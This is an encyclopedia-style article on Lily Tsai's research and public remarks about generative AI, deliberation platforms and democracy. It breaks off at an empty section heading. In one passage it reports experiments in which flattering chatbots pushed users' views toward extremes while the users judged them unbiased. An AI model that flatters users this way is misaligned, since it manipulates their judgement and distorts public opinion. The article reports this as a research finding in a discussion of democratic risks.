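# Lily Tsai's public talks and interviews on AI, trust and democracy

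## Lily Tsai's work on trust and the record of public remarks on AI

Lily L. Tsai is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how citizens hold their governments to account. In 2014 she founded the MIT Governance Lab (MIT GOV/LAB), which she still directs. Most of her research concerns Asia and Africa, and little of it concerns computers. Since January 2024, though, she has spoken publicly several times about democracy and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. She is interested in whether such systems could help large numbers of people discuss public questions, and in what they might damage in the process.

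### The Governance Lab and the problem of losing a vote

Lily Tsai is the Ford Professor of Political Science, a former chair of the MIT faculty and the director of MIT GOV/LAB, according to the lab's profile of her, *Lily L. Tsai*. Social scientists, behavioral scientists and design researchers at the lab test ways to get citizens to engage with government and officials to respond. Much of this work is done with outside partners, including social enterprises, funders and governments, according to *Empowered Citizens, Accountable Governments*, MIT's short account of the lab. The account includes a picture of Tanzanians voting for hypothetical candidates in one of the lab's experiments. In it, Tsai argues that poverty and development are "not just—or even primarily—economic problems". For example, a village may need a way to make an official build a road, as well as the money for it.

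In her first book, *Accountability Without Democracy* (2007), Tsai asked how people in rural China get roads, schools and other services out of officials where elections and similar checks are weak. In her second, *When People Want Punishment* (2021), she described how authoritarian leaders can gain support by punishing wrongdoers conspicuously. In a related article of the same year, Tsai, Minh Trinh and Shiyao Liu argued that anticorruption campaigns are popular in China because a government that completes one shows that it is capable, and because the punishment itself signals that the government has moral commitments.

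Christine Thielman, who interviewed Tsai for MIT's magazine *Spectrum* in 2025, puts another question at the center of Tsai's career: why do members of a community accept a decision they disagree with? If those who disagree won't cooperate, the rest must force them or abandon the decision, so a community that makes many decisions together needs people who will cooperate even when they lose. Tsai has studied this question in village assemblies and town hall meetings in Kenya, Tanzania, Liberia, the Philippines, rural China and Hagerstown, Maryland. She traces her interest to growing up in the United States as the child of war refugees, which meant, she told Thielman, that she "could never take communication and translation for granted".

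### What the research found about trust

The clearest case comes from the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in Liberia. Containing the disease required people to change their daily habits, and the state could not watch everyone. Tsai, Robert Blair and Benjamin Morse analyzed a large representative survey in Monrovia, the capital, and reported in 2017 that residents who distrusted the government took fewer precautions against Ebola and complied less with its control policies.

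People who distrust the government may also differ in other ways, such as how well the state has served them, and those differences could explain some of the gap in behavior. The Monrovia survey therefore shows that trust and compliance went together during the crisis, but not how much raising trust would increase compliance.

Trust has proved hard to raise. In 2021 Tsai and a large team published a study of community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, in Colombia, Brazil, Liberia, Uganda, Pakistan and the Philippines. They concluded that the programs neither increased citizens' trust in the police nor reduced crime. In a 2026 study in Kenya, Tsai and three colleagues tested whether a government gains trust by working with a company that people already trust. They told people about a new online portal for public services and randomly varied whether the provider was a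 company, the government, or a partnership between them. According to MIT GOV/LAB's summary, they found no evidence that trust transferred from the company to the government.

An earlier Kenyan study, which Tsai wrote with Evan Lieberman and Daniel Posner in 2014, examined a large program in two districts that gave citizens information meant to spur them to act on their children's learning. Here too, the researchers found no evidence that the program changed what people did, in private or in public.

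None of these null results concerns online discussion, and a portal for public services is very different from a debate about policy. Still, they are a reason to doubt some of the simpler hopes for civic technology. In the policing study, more contact with officials did not produce trust, and in the Kenyan schools study, more information did not produce action. A proposal to build trust with a website therefore needs to explain why the website would do better.

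Refusal is not always a sign of distrust, either. In a 2015 article on rural China, Tsai described what she calls constructive noncompliance, in which citizens disobey a policy and justify doing so as a way of telling decision-makers that it fits local conditions badly. These citizens may still think well of the government. The distinction matters for any scheme that judges its success by whether people accept decisions, because a community can look harmonious when its members have stopped passing on bad news.

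### From the town hall to the internet

Before chatbots became widely available, this line of work already dealt with whether public discussion could survive the move online. By 2015 the lab had a project called *Democracy Online*, on how officials regard what citizens tell them over the internet compared with what they hear through traditional channels. In August 2020 Tsai gave a short talk on trust in the technologies that governments were adopting against Covid-19.

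Tsai explains her worry about that move most plainly in the *Spectrum* interview, where she told Thielman that when people talk in person, their views "almost always change at least a little bit". Online conversations are much easier to leave. Tsai recalled asking a student what happened when classmates got onto heated topics. The student answered that they just leave the channel, and that in real life they leave the room. Tsai worries that people who leave never learn why others disagree with them, and so cannot work with them on decisions that bind everybody. Members of a village assembly stay because they are physically present and will meet again tomorrow. An online forum lacks both conditions, so its designers would have to find some other reason for people to stay.

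The argument is plausible, but the remark about views changing in person is a fieldworker's observation, not tied in the interview to any particular study, and the people who come to a town meeting may be the ones most willing to listen. The meaning of "trust" also shifts. The Monrovia survey measured trust in a government, while the online work is mostly about trust between citizens who disagree. Someone can get on well with a political opponent and still believe nothing the ministry of health says. Acceptance links the two kinds of trust, since people who feel they had a fair hearing may be more willing to live with the outcome. That link is a hypothesis about online discussion, and the earlier studies of trust in government do not establish it.

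The lab as a whole has moved in the same direction. In a July 2025 newsletter, MIT GOV/LAB said it was looking for online tools to help people pause and consider the perspectives of those they disagree with, and asked what AI can and cannot do for democracy. These are statements by the lab, not by Tsai personally.

### Deliberation, platforms and polarization

Political scientists use *deliberation* to mean discussion in which people give reasons, hear the reasons of others and may revise their views before a collective decision. An opinion poll does not qualify, because participants do not have to answer one another. Most comment threads do not qualify either, since they lead to no decision and few people join them prepared to change their minds.

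A deliberation platform is a website built for structured public discussion of a policy question. General social media is designed for other purposes, and policy discussion there is a by-product. The platform closest to Tsai's work is deliberation.io, which her lab built with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and has tried out with the city government of Washington, DC. This distinction helps in reading her remarks, because she attributes much of the harm she describes, such as anger and the retreat of moderate people from public argument, to the design of social media and not to generative AI.

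*Polarization* commonly means either that political groups move apart on policy, such as taxes or schools, or that they come to dislike each other more, regardless of their views on policy. The two often occur together, but a tool could bring people's policy positions closer without reducing the dislike. Tsai has touched on both. Her April 2024 talk focused on party loyalties that override the rest of a person's identity and on heated online confrontation, which is closer to the second meaning. In May 2026 she made a claim about polarization in policy views, saying that a chatbot moderates people's positions.

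### The public record since 2024

Tsai's remarks on AI come from four occasions. John Werner's *Forbes* article *Generative AI And Our Political Life* covered a panel in Davos, Switzerland, during the week of the World Economic Forum. The Boston Global Forum, a policy organization, then posted the text of a conference session as Pentland and Tsai's *Creating New Models for a Better World with AI* (2024). Alex "Sandy" Pentland is an MIT professor who wrote three pieces on digital platforms and democracy with Tsai that year, one of them with four other co-authors. Thielman's interview followed in 2025, and MIT News' *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* covered a panel at MIT in 2026.

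| Date | Occasion | Format | Main subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | Imagination in Action, Davos | Panel | Populism, social media and calmer online spaces | Excerpts from a *Forbes* article, mixing quotation and paraphrase |
| 30 April 2024 | Boston Global Forum conference | Talk | Online platforms for wider public participation | Published text, posted 20 May 2024 |
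| 2025 (on the lab's news list in May) | MIT's *Spectrum* magazine | Interview | Trust, disagreement and AI aids to discussion | Edited magazine feature |
| 12 May 2026 | AI and Society Forum, MIT | Panel | AI and democratic principles | University news report with a few sentences from Tsai |

In December 2023 Tsai also joined two episodes of a design podcast, which Moreau, Davis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Design As S1E5* as a discussion of citizenship and design. A week after the 2026 panel, MIT held a symposium on neuroscience and democracy. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences had listed her as a speaker, and one guiding question was how research on the brain might improve trust and participation. A November 2024 *Boston Review* article, *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, quotes a paper that Tsai wrote with five colleagues, so it adds nothing to the record of her spoken remarks.

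All four accounts in the table come from sources with a stake in the occasion. MIT, Tsai's employer, publishes *Spectrum* and MIT News, and the Boston Global Forum hosted the talk that it published. The *Forbes* article is also less independent than it looks, since Imagination in Action, which ran the Davos event, names Werner as its chief executive. These ties are no reason to doubt the quotations, but they do mean that nobody in these accounts presses Tsai on a weak point, so objections have to come from other sources.

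The Davos panel was also short. The organizers' draft schedule allotted it fifteen minutes, which Tsai shared with others, including Gabriele Mazzini, a European Commission official who worked on the European Union's AI Act. Tsai's direct quotations are clear. She argued that anxious people may accept a demagogue's promise of "social and moral order" and tolerate the dismantling of democratic institutions, an argument that recalls her book *When People Want Punishment*. She also asked for online spaces that are "slower, cooler and less viral". But when Werner writes that chatbots may advise people on how to craft effective rhetoric, the wording is his. Coaching people to be persuasive is rather different from helping them reflect, and one reporter's paraphrase is poor grounds for attributing the idea to Tsai.

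The April 2024 talk is by far the fullest source, at about a thousand words, and the only one that develops an argument from start to finish. It is a published text and reads like one, so it may differ from what the audience heard. Tsai presents it as joint work with Pentland, and her discussion of AI's risks draws on the paper she wrote with five co-authors, which *Boston Review* later quoted. The text is therefore good evidence of what she was willing to argue under her own name, but weaker evidence of which ideas began with her. It also cites "studies" and "experiments" several times without naming them.

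In the *Spectrum* feature, Thielman chose the quotations and wrote the passages that join them. But some of the most interesting claims are in Tsai's own words, including one about discussions with AI moderators, which are systems that guide or police a conversation among people. She attributes that finding to "pilot research", and the feature gives no numbers for it.

The record for May 2026 is the thinnest. MIT News quotes four full sentences from Tsai, but the report's most striking claim, that AI in many ways runs against the norms a healthy democracy needs, appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, without any examples or qualifications she may have given. Two MIT colleagues spoke on the same panel, and their points are easy to confuse with hers. Bailey Flanigan criticized the use of AI to hurry people toward consensus, and Charles Stewart III feared that AI could bring chaos during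 and after elections. Werner also wrote about this panel for *Forbes*, and the notice of his article by Daniel (2026), in *AI and our human societies*, quotes Flanigan but not Tsai.

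## The case for online platforms that widen public participation

In an April 2024 talk, Tsai said that for much of human history, people made collective decisions in small groups whose members had similar concerns. As societies grew and had to coordinate over longer distances, they sent representatives, who do not always want what their constituents want. When their aims differ, officials may turn corrupt or a small elite may steer decisions to benefit itself. Tsai argued that online networks make "digitally enabled direct democracy at scale" possible because they let huge numbers of people talk and decide together.

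*Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism* (Tsai and Pentland, 2024), a longer essay, fills in some of the talk's steps. It appeared in *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection about possible futures with AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) held the collection's launch that September, and Tsai was on one of the panels. The essay shares much of its wording with the talk, but Tsai wrote it with Pentland, so it presents their joint argument and not her view alone.

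### Large networks and who decides

In the talk, Tsai supports the hope for direct democracy by citing experiments, some involving tens of millions of people, which suggest that large networks of non-experts can make practical decisions. The Digitalist Papers essay adds that they can do so only if people and communities with similar concerns share knowledge and have information about what they recently did and how it turned out.

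Those conditions narrow the claim a good deal. Amateur investors come close to meeting them, since they all want to make money and soon learn from prices who was right. Citizens arguing about immigration want different things and may wait years to learn what a policy did. So the experiments are better evidence that large groups can decide some things well than that a divided country could govern itself online.

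The talk is also vague about how much the public would decide. "Direct democracy" usually means that citizens settle a question themselves, as in a referendum. But Tsai mostly describes discussion, and one of her two examples, Pol.is, collects opinions on questions that governments pose. Representatives would still make the decisions there, and those decisions could differ from what their constituents want.

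### National politics and the loss of connections

Tsai anticipates the objection that a national platform could make politics even more national. She said Americans have turned away from local matters, such as truancy and empty shops on Main Street, and become fixated on national politics. Their party loyalties have hardened into "mega-identities", so that a vote also indicates religion, race, neighborhood and even favorite grocery store. That observation comes from the political scientist Liliana Mason, whom the essay quotes by name, though the published talk repeats it almost word for word without credit. When so many differences line up with party, people have many reasons to avoid the other camp, and they come to see its members as bad as well as mistaken.

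Tsai and Pentland see reviving local politics as a partial remedy, because neighbors who work together on something tangible may form ties that cut across party lines. But after 40 years of Americans sorting themselves by where they live, many towns are, in the words of the Digitalist Papers essay, "effectively mini-one-party states". Reviving politics inside such a town could strengthen the town's partisan bloc, so Tsai and Pentland also want connections between places.

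Churches, unions and fraternal organizations once provided many of these connections, but they have declined since the 1970s. The essay describes a shift to "checkbook participation", in which people pay an organization's professional staff to do good works and campaign on their behalf. With that shift, people lost regular practice in making decisions as a group, such as agreeing on what to do about a lodge's leaking roof. People still argue about politics online, but nothing requires them to reach an agreement.

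The old associations are an awkward model because many excluded people by race, religion or sex. Still, the point about practice is the most useful step in the argument, and it sets a demanding standard for online platforms. A website that only hosts discussion would not replace what a union branch or a parish council did, because its users would have no decisions to make.

### Why existing social media will not do

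In the 2025 interview, Tsai told Thielman that the design of social media stops people from working things out together. As a result, "the moderate majority disappears, and that just makes the extremes get more extreme". This process could reinforce itself, because each moderate who leaves a heated channel makes it less pleasant for those who remain. The loss of moderates also fits the student's remark about leaving the room. In the 2024 talk, Tsai had described two responses to online confrontation, neither of which involves negotiation: some people retreat to like-minded company and others join the fight.

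The interview gives no data for this, but *Toward building deliberative digital media* (Pentland and Tsai, 2024) partly supports it. The article cites a mathematical analysis by Pentland and two colleagues, who found that a very few accounts inevitably come to dominate platforms like today's. The loudest accounts gain followers fastest, which makes them louder still. Extreme claims also attract reposts, and reposts earn the platforms money. This would explain how most people could go unheard. It does not show that the unheard people are moderate, or that those who stay become more extreme in their opinions rather than just more visible.

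Pentland and Tsai suggest taxing influential accounts according to their number of followers, perhaps exempting the first 10,000. They would also add an extra step before reposting, because prompts to think about accuracy have reduced the spread of false information in experiments. Companies that depend on engagement for revenue would probably lose money from that step. Pentland and Tsai conclude that most current platforms may be unsuitable for discussing controversial topics, which is why they are interested in building new ones.

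### Reserved sociability

A new platform would have to make people want to take part, and then get them to consider the needs of others. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who studied American democracy in the 1830s, praised town meetings as schools where people learned to use and enjoy liberty. Tsai observes that Americans now go to fewer of them and don't enjoy the ones they attend.

Tsai proposes "reserved sociability," letting people take part at a distance they choose. In the talk, she compares this to a balcony over a street, where a resident can watch a public event and decide whether to go down. She also draws on Jane Jacobs, the writer on cities, who observed that urban diversity is wonderful when it brings people together without forcing them too close. People who feel crowded withdraw into their private spaces. The Digitalist Papers essay adds the example of the edge of a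 town square, where someone who has had enough of the main conversation can start another under a tree and still listen to the first. Tsai and Pentland argue that people on today's platforms have lost the ability to adjust their distance and can only face the whole quarrel or stay away.

Several design features follow from these images. Summaries and visualizations let a newcomer see the overall shape of a debate without reading every angry post, much as someone on a balcony sees the crowd before hearing any one voice. Users choose when and how to join. The platform checks that each participant is a real person entitled to take part, but keeps names hidden so joining feels safe. Tsai would also like these sites to make use of the pleasure people take in people-watching and eavesdropping.

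In her 2025 interview with Thielman, Tsai extended the idea from distance between people to distance between opinions. She said she was encouraged by research on online deliberation in which participants first saw views like their own and then gradually saw different ones. These participants were more likely to feel represented and to regard the process as legitimate.

However, if moderate people have already fallen silent, the balcony may keep them silent by giving them a more comfortable place to watch from. Neighbors can call up to someone on a real balcony, but nobody can see an anonymous reader. Tsai expects people to "gradually wade into discussions" as they become interested, but she gives no figures in the talk on how many do. A platform could fairly easily use its records to measure what share of those who begin by watching ever vote or comment.

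### The School of Possibilities and Pol.is

Tsai gave two platforms as examples. The School of Possibilities, an AI-enabled platform for public engagement on school reform, had a pilot in Romania. Tsai does not say in the talk how many people took part, what the AI did or whether any reform followed, so the example shows only that such a platform has been tried.

Pol.is is much better known, and Pentland and Tsai describe in detail how it works. A government poses a policy question. Citizens open verified but anonymous accounts and vote for or against one another's comments. They have to vote on other people's comments before posting their own, and can post only a very few a day. There is no reply button. The software then groups people who vote alike and draws a map of the opinions, so that everyone can see where people disagree and which statements have support on both sides.

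Pentland and Tsai suggest this map gives people a reason to write comments their opponents could accept, which may gradually narrow the gaps. They quote Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, who said that without a reply button "people stop wasting time on the divisive statements". The limit on comments also keeps influencers and campaigns from dominating the discussion.

Pol.is suits reserved sociability well. The map lets people observe from a distance, and a vote is a small first step for someone who has only been watching. But Pol.is does less to help people understand each other, which makes it an odd fit for deliberation. A user who sees that half the participants oppose a proposal can't ask any of them why. Unless someone happens to explain in a separate comment, Pol.is works rather like an opinion poll in which the respondents write the questions.

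The evidence for its effects is also modest. Pentland and Tsai report that governments on three continents have used it successfully, and they mention press accounts of consensus within two or three weeks. They expect the map to reduce polarization, partly because seeing other people's opinions improved financial decisions in experiments. That result may not apply to political opponents, who are not trying to guess the same number.

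### Berliner's objection

All of this assumes that better discussion would lead to better government. Daniel Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubts this in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*. He opens with examples of optimism about civic technology, including Tsai and her colleagues' claim that online platforms and generative AI offer "extraordinary new opportunities" for people to deliberate together at scale.

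Berliner accepts that politicians ignore what the public wants partly because they often misjudge it, but he thinks the main causes lie in who holds power. If officials have no incentive to do what citizens ask, collecting many more views will do little to change how officials behave. It may even do harm by distracting people from other problems and making an unresponsive government look legitimate. Berliner calls such participation "window dressing", a phrase he takes from the health policy expert Sherry Arnstein.

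Berliner thinks public input can help when citizens point out problems nobody had noticed or suggest new solutions, as in city complaint systems and citizens' assemblies on climate policy. Even there, AI's usefulness depends on what officials want to learn. In *Information Processing in Participatory Institutions*, a separate review of research, Berliner classifies information by how specific and how novel it is, and asks whether experts, ordinary people or algorithms should process each kind. Software can readily count how many residents oppose a bus lane, but it may take someone who knows the street to see why one comment about a school crossing matters more than the other four hundred. A map built from voting patterns can also miss such a comment, since it favors what many people have already endorsed.

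Some evidence supports his emphasis on incentives. *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation* (2024) reports interviews with seven politicians and thirteen public servants about using language-processing software to analyze citizens' opinions. Both groups focused on their own needs, including career advancement. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys the public about AI, asked 1,040 people what stops them from having a say in community decisions, and 48.7% said a main obstacle was their belief that their view would not change anything. Even if these people are wrong about their influence, a more pleasant website would not bring them in, because discomfort isn't what keeps them away.

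Goodwill might not be enough either. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. The Digitalist Papers essay calls for public bodies to regulate or run these platforms. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it could let an official keep unwelcome subjects off the site.

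### A reply, and what would test it

Tsai does not directly answer Berliner in her public remarks, and she and Pentland concede part of his case in their co-authored work. They ask why members of marginalized communities should spend time, attention and data fees on discussions in which they have little influence. They note that even compulsory voting, as in Australia and Brazil, leaves such communities with little influence over outcomes. They suggest that platforms run a lottery, which could award extra tickets to people who back policies that prove popular. In one study they cite, a cash lottery raised turnout, apparently most among people of lower socioeconomic status.

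This gives citizens a reason to participate but doesn't encourage officials to listen. It would also reward people for guessing what the majority wants, which is hard to reconcile with Tsai's insistence in the 2024 talk on protecting minority views.

A better reply is that platforms could influence politicians through elections. Pentland and Tsai discuss a large American study, co-authored by Pentland, of why voters who value democracy support politicians who undermine it. People who knew more about the other side's intentions trusted it more to respect democratic norms, and they voted more often for candidates who supported democracy. If fear of the other party keeps people voting for a bad politician, a platform that reduces that fear could lose that politician votes, even if the politician never reads the comments on it. However, the study tested information about opponents, not a deliberation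 platform.

Tsai's research in rural China suggests another source of pressure. In *Accountability Without Democracy*, she found that villages had better public services where officials belonged to the same temple or lineage groups as other villagers, because serving the group earned them moral standing in it. Her explanation is a theory of incentives, which Berliner says the optimists lack. But it favors platforms where local officials take part under their own names, among people whose good opinion they value, over vast anonymous forums that don't offer this incentive.

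Tsai and Berliner may also want different things from participation. *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, the paper that Berliner quotes, aims to help people understand each other as well as to help governments make "more effective and responsive policy decisions". Citizens might learn to live with their opponents even if no official listened. The danger is that a platform could make people feel well represented and so lead them to accept decisions they never influenced.

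So neither attendance figures nor satisfaction surveys can settle the question. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* calls for a clear connection between what governments hear and the decisions they make. A city could test for one by recording what officials intend to do about each pending question, then choosing at random which questions go to a deliberation platform. The test would depend on cases where the public wants something different from what officials intended. If officials change course after reading a private summary, they were missing information, and Tsai's hopes look reasonable. If they change course only when the results are public or an election is near, Berliner is right about incentives, though the platform may still be useful for applying pressure. If they don't change course at all, the city has spent a lot on collecting opinions that don't affect its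 decisions.

Tsai called for rigorous evaluation of AI tools at the May 2026 panel, MIT News reported. Her earlier work includes an experiment in China with Trinh, listed by MIT GOV/LAB, on whether accountable, responsive government increases support for property taxes. A city trial could look for a similar effect by tracking people whose advice officials rejected and checking whether those who got an explanation returned for the next question.

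## The dangers Tsai sees in AI and the design principles offered against them

If a deliberation platform began to influence a city's decisions, people would have more reason to manipulate it, and any bias in its software would do more damage. At the April 2024 session where Pentland and Tsai each spoke, Tsai listed several ways generative AI could spoil such a platform. She gave most of them only a sentence or two, so the details of how they might happen have to come largely from other sources.

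### How AI could distort a discussion

Tsai did not want people to be persuaded merely because a chatbot can write in "friendlier or more authoritative voices". Someone who is tired or unsure may agree with a chatbot that sounds kind or well informed without hearing a better reason. A single chatbot might also talk to thousands of participants, so a slight bias in its tone could shift what looks like public opinion.

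A friendly voice can push people apart as well. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite experiments in which chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain. The participants regarded the flattering chatbots as unbiased. (Enríquez and Pentland have both written with Tsai, but she is not an author of this paper.)

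Tsai called it helpful that AI can suggest policy statements most people are likely to accept, but she also feared that this efficiency would leave less room for new ideas. A system that predicts agreement has to work from opinions people already hold. In a dispute over parking, it may find a compromise between more spaces and fewer but miss one resident's idea of closing the street to cars on Saturdays. People also have less reason to keep thinking once they have a tolerable compromise.

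Participants could also become so dependent on AI that they stop engaging critically with the issues and other people's views. Tsai's design makes this harder to avoid, because reserved sociability relies on summaries that let people follow a debate from a distance. A resident who reads only the summary learns that others oppose a bus lane but never has to answer their arguments. Enríquez and colleagues would make AI help optional and have it offer several suggestions instead of one, since people tend to anchor on a single recommendation.

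Tsai also warned about "differential censorship", in which moderation silences some viewpoints more than others. For example, a model that removes hostile comments could misclassify one neighborhood's blunt speech as hostile but miss another's polite contempt. The first neighborhood would then lose far more of its comments, even though the written rule is the same for both.

Tsai attributed bias in AI models to their training data and to choices by their designers. Chara Podimata, who studies algorithms at MIT's business school, presented related evidence at the 2026 forum. According to MIT News, she tracked 12 major models during the 2024 US presidential election season and found that their responses varied dramatically with users' stated demographics and political leanings.

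Tsai said outsiders can manipulate discussions too, but she did not describe how. They might flood a platform with fake accounts or post many slightly different comments to change what the AI reports as the general view.

Any of these problems could keep minorities from being heard, and summaries can do so unintentionally. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI-written summaries systematically underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the comments. An official who read only the summary would not know that views were missing, but the people who held them probably would. A platform should at least let those people flag the omission before the summary goes to the official.

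### Real people without public names

Tsai proposes to counter fake accounts with identity authentication, which would confirm that participants are real people entitled to take part. She said in the talk that this need not compromise anonymity, but did not explain how.

Part of the answer is to verify users separately from the discussion, as with the verified but anonymous Pol.is accounts that Pentland and Tsai describe. These accounts hide who wrote a comment from other users, but still prevent one person from running many accounts.

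That hides names from other users, though not necessarily from the platform's operator, which matters if the operator is the government people are criticizing. In a stronger version, a separate body such as an election office would check who is eligible and give each of them a digital pass. The platform would accept the pass without learning the person's name, and cryptography could prevent the office from recognizing the pass later. Tsai has not said publicly which version she prefers.

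Even the stronger version would not stop a verified resident from pasting in comments that a chatbot wrote. In a small town, a detailed complaint may identify its author anyway. Somebody also has to decide who is "entitled". For example, a platform on school reform that admits only registered voters would shut out most of the pupils.

### What Tsai has said about misinformation

Tsai has said little in public about misinformation. In her 2024 talk, she mentioned bots that yell at people and incite virtual mobs, as well as outside manipulation of discussions. The Digitalist Papers essay makes a similar remark about bots and mobs. Neither the 2025 interview nor the MIT News report on the 2026 panel quotes her on deepfakes or false election news. In his own part of the 2024 event, Pentland blamed feedback mechanisms in social media for "misinformation and societal distress".

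Pentland and Tsai write in their article that misinformation now spreads much faster than in earlier generations, though it is unclear whether it is more common or more harmful. False claims therefore often reach people while they are still considering what experts have said, which probably weakens the experts' authority more than a later rumor would. Most of the misinformation people see comes from a very small group of accounts with large followings.

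Pentland and Tsai also warn that generative AI could dramatically worsen some of the problems of digital media, but their remedies for misinformation mostly concern how social media platforms work. Identity checks would help against bots but not against false claims that real people believe and repeat.

### Four principles and five values

Tsai, Pentland and four co-authors published a framework for these risks in the white paper *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms* on 26 March 2024, about five weeks before the talk. They derive four minimum requirements from liberal, republican and democratic political thought, and also want platforms to be transparent and accountable to the public. Enríquez and colleagues later adopted nearly the same four principles, and the middle column of this table draws on their explanations of each one. The last column lists the values Tsai named at the 2026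 panel.

| Principle in the 2024 white paper | What it requires | Tsai's values in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve agency and autonomy | People make their own choices without manipulation | Agency, autonomy |
| Encourage mutual respect | AI helps keep discussion civil without suppressing real disagreement | Mutual respect |
| Promote fairness, equality and inclusion | Everyone can contribute, and no person, bot or elite group dominates | Political equality, inclusion |
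| Augment active citizenship | AI helps citizens with civic work and does not do it for them | No direct counterpart |

The lists match closely, except that Tsai left out the fourth principle in one spoken sentence. That does not mean she has dropped it, especially since she told Thielman in 2025 that she wanted AI that "augments rather than substitutes for human participation". In 2026 she put more weight on the people who build the systems, saying that designers had to hold the values as their own commitments as well as design principles.

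The principles can conflict. A filter that removes insults serves mutual respect, but it violates equality if it misclassifies one group's comments more often than others'.

Pentland and Tsai's article discusses a model that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to write statements on which a group with diverse opinions would agree. Participants preferred these to human-written statements more than 65% of the time. Pentland and Tsai say that simply presenting such a statement may be "leading the witness", which would reduce people's agency. To preserve that agency, they suggest that participants write their own statements and that the AI estimate how many more people might agree if the writer changed one or two places. The writer can then decide whether the extra support is worth the change.

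This protects agency better than it protects minority views. Someone with an unpopular but well-founded opinion would keep getting advice to water it down.

### Whether AI should help people agree

Bailey Flanigan, Tsai's colleague in political science, raised a broader objection at the 2026 panel to using AI to speed up consensus. She granted that it is easier and more efficient, but MIT News quotes her as saying that it "loses a lot of these procedural elements of democracy", the rituals through which people come together and decide. At a public hearing, for instance, officials may have to sit through two hours of complaints. An AI summary would save them most of that time, but the people complaining would no longer see anyone listening to them.

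According to Enríquez and colleagues, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argued in 2024 that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, organize and hold leaders to account. Lazar and Manuali, like Flanigan, think that parts of the democratic process are valuable regardless of the decisions they produce. They also argue that people with deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures, which AI could displace.

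In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue for a larger role for AI. They base their argument on the Habermas Machine, a successor to the DeepMind system that Pentland and Tsai discussed. In the experiments, up to five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system chose which statements to show by counting the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants then ranked those statements and criticized the winner, and the machine wrote revised versions for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

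Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share. This is the best evidence against Tsai's fear that AI will drown out minorities. But a minority in a group of five is one or two people, each of whom can criticize the draft directly, whereas forty people among a thousand are much easier to overlook.

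To handle a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing them into a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters together. People could inspect the statements from every stage, which is an advantage over a single enormous summary. But a view held by one person at every table could lose at all hundred tables, even though a tenth of the residents share it.

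Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that statements for very large groups might be short and bland. They also note that the original system had no special mechanism for producing varied drafts. Both points support Tsai's concern about new ideas.

The participants also never talked to one another. This freed them from social pressure, but they may have missed some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people need that trust and empathy to accept a decision in the long run. This is the main issue for Tsai, since much of her research is about why people cooperate with decisions they opposed. A shopkeeper may approve a carefully worded statement about bus lanes after 15 minutes and still oppose a bus lane outside the shop.

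Tsai's position is between those of Flanigan and Tessler's group. In the talk, she accepted that faster consensus can be useful, and she and Pentland saw promise in DeepMind's approach if it had a better interface. On formal decisions, she is closer to Lazar and Manuali. Restating the white paper's principles, she and Pentland say AI systems should not "serve as our representatives in policy deliberation or policymaking processes".

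Her hopes for direct democracy make that position harder to maintain. AI that drafts proposals arguably belongs to the informal public sphere when the platform only advises a council, but it helps write the ballot when citizens use the platform to make binding decisions. Tsai has not said publicly whether she would remove the AI in that case.

Enríquez and colleagues favor AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, and they think AI that generates consensus statements risks replacing human deliberation. If this were used as a rule, Pol.is would pass and the Habermas Machine probably would not. The tool that Pentland and Tsai propose is a borderline case, because people write the statements but the AI shows them which changes would win support.

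### From direct democracy to democratic norms

Tsai's remarks seem to grow more cautious over time. In 2024 she spoke of "digitally enabled direct democracy at scale". In 2025 she called AI a tool that might help people "build our muscles for reasoned reflection", and stressed that it should support human participation. In 2026, in MIT News's paraphrase, she said that AI in many ways runs against the norms and commitments a healthy democracy needs.

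The occasions explain much of this. Tsai opened her 2024 talk by turning from the governance of AI to "governance with AI", so her subject was what the technology could do for democracy. The 2025 feature described her career and her team's projects, so it naturally favored tools the team was building. The 2026 panel covered AI's general effects on democracy, including possible harm to democratic norms, and a reporter summarized her part in a few sentences. An editor's cuts could also explain why "direct democracy" does not appear in the later pieces.

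Much of Tsai's position has also stayed the same. The white paper called for AI that augments citizenship before her 2024 talk, and that talk included a long list of risks. At the 2026 panel, she still said there were "absolutely examples" of AI having positive effects on democracy.

Even so, her views may have changed, since AI changed a great deal over those two years. But she has not publicly withdrawn her earlier hope, and it is compatible with her later warning. A chatbot built to please its users may well undermine democratic norms unless someone designs it to do otherwise, as the white paper recommended in 2024.

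## What tests of chatbots in political discussion have found

Tsai's own example of a chatbot that helps democracy is a "Socratic dialogue chatbot" that her team built. At the May 2026 panel, she said it asks people to explain the thinking behind their positions, which seems to moderate those positions. According to MIT News, she also said her research had shown that some people are more comfortable interacting with machines. In her 2025 interview with Thielman, she made two other claims that an experiment could test: that AI moderators help people consider new ideas, and that people feel better represented when a discussion starts with views like their own.

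### How deliberation.io works

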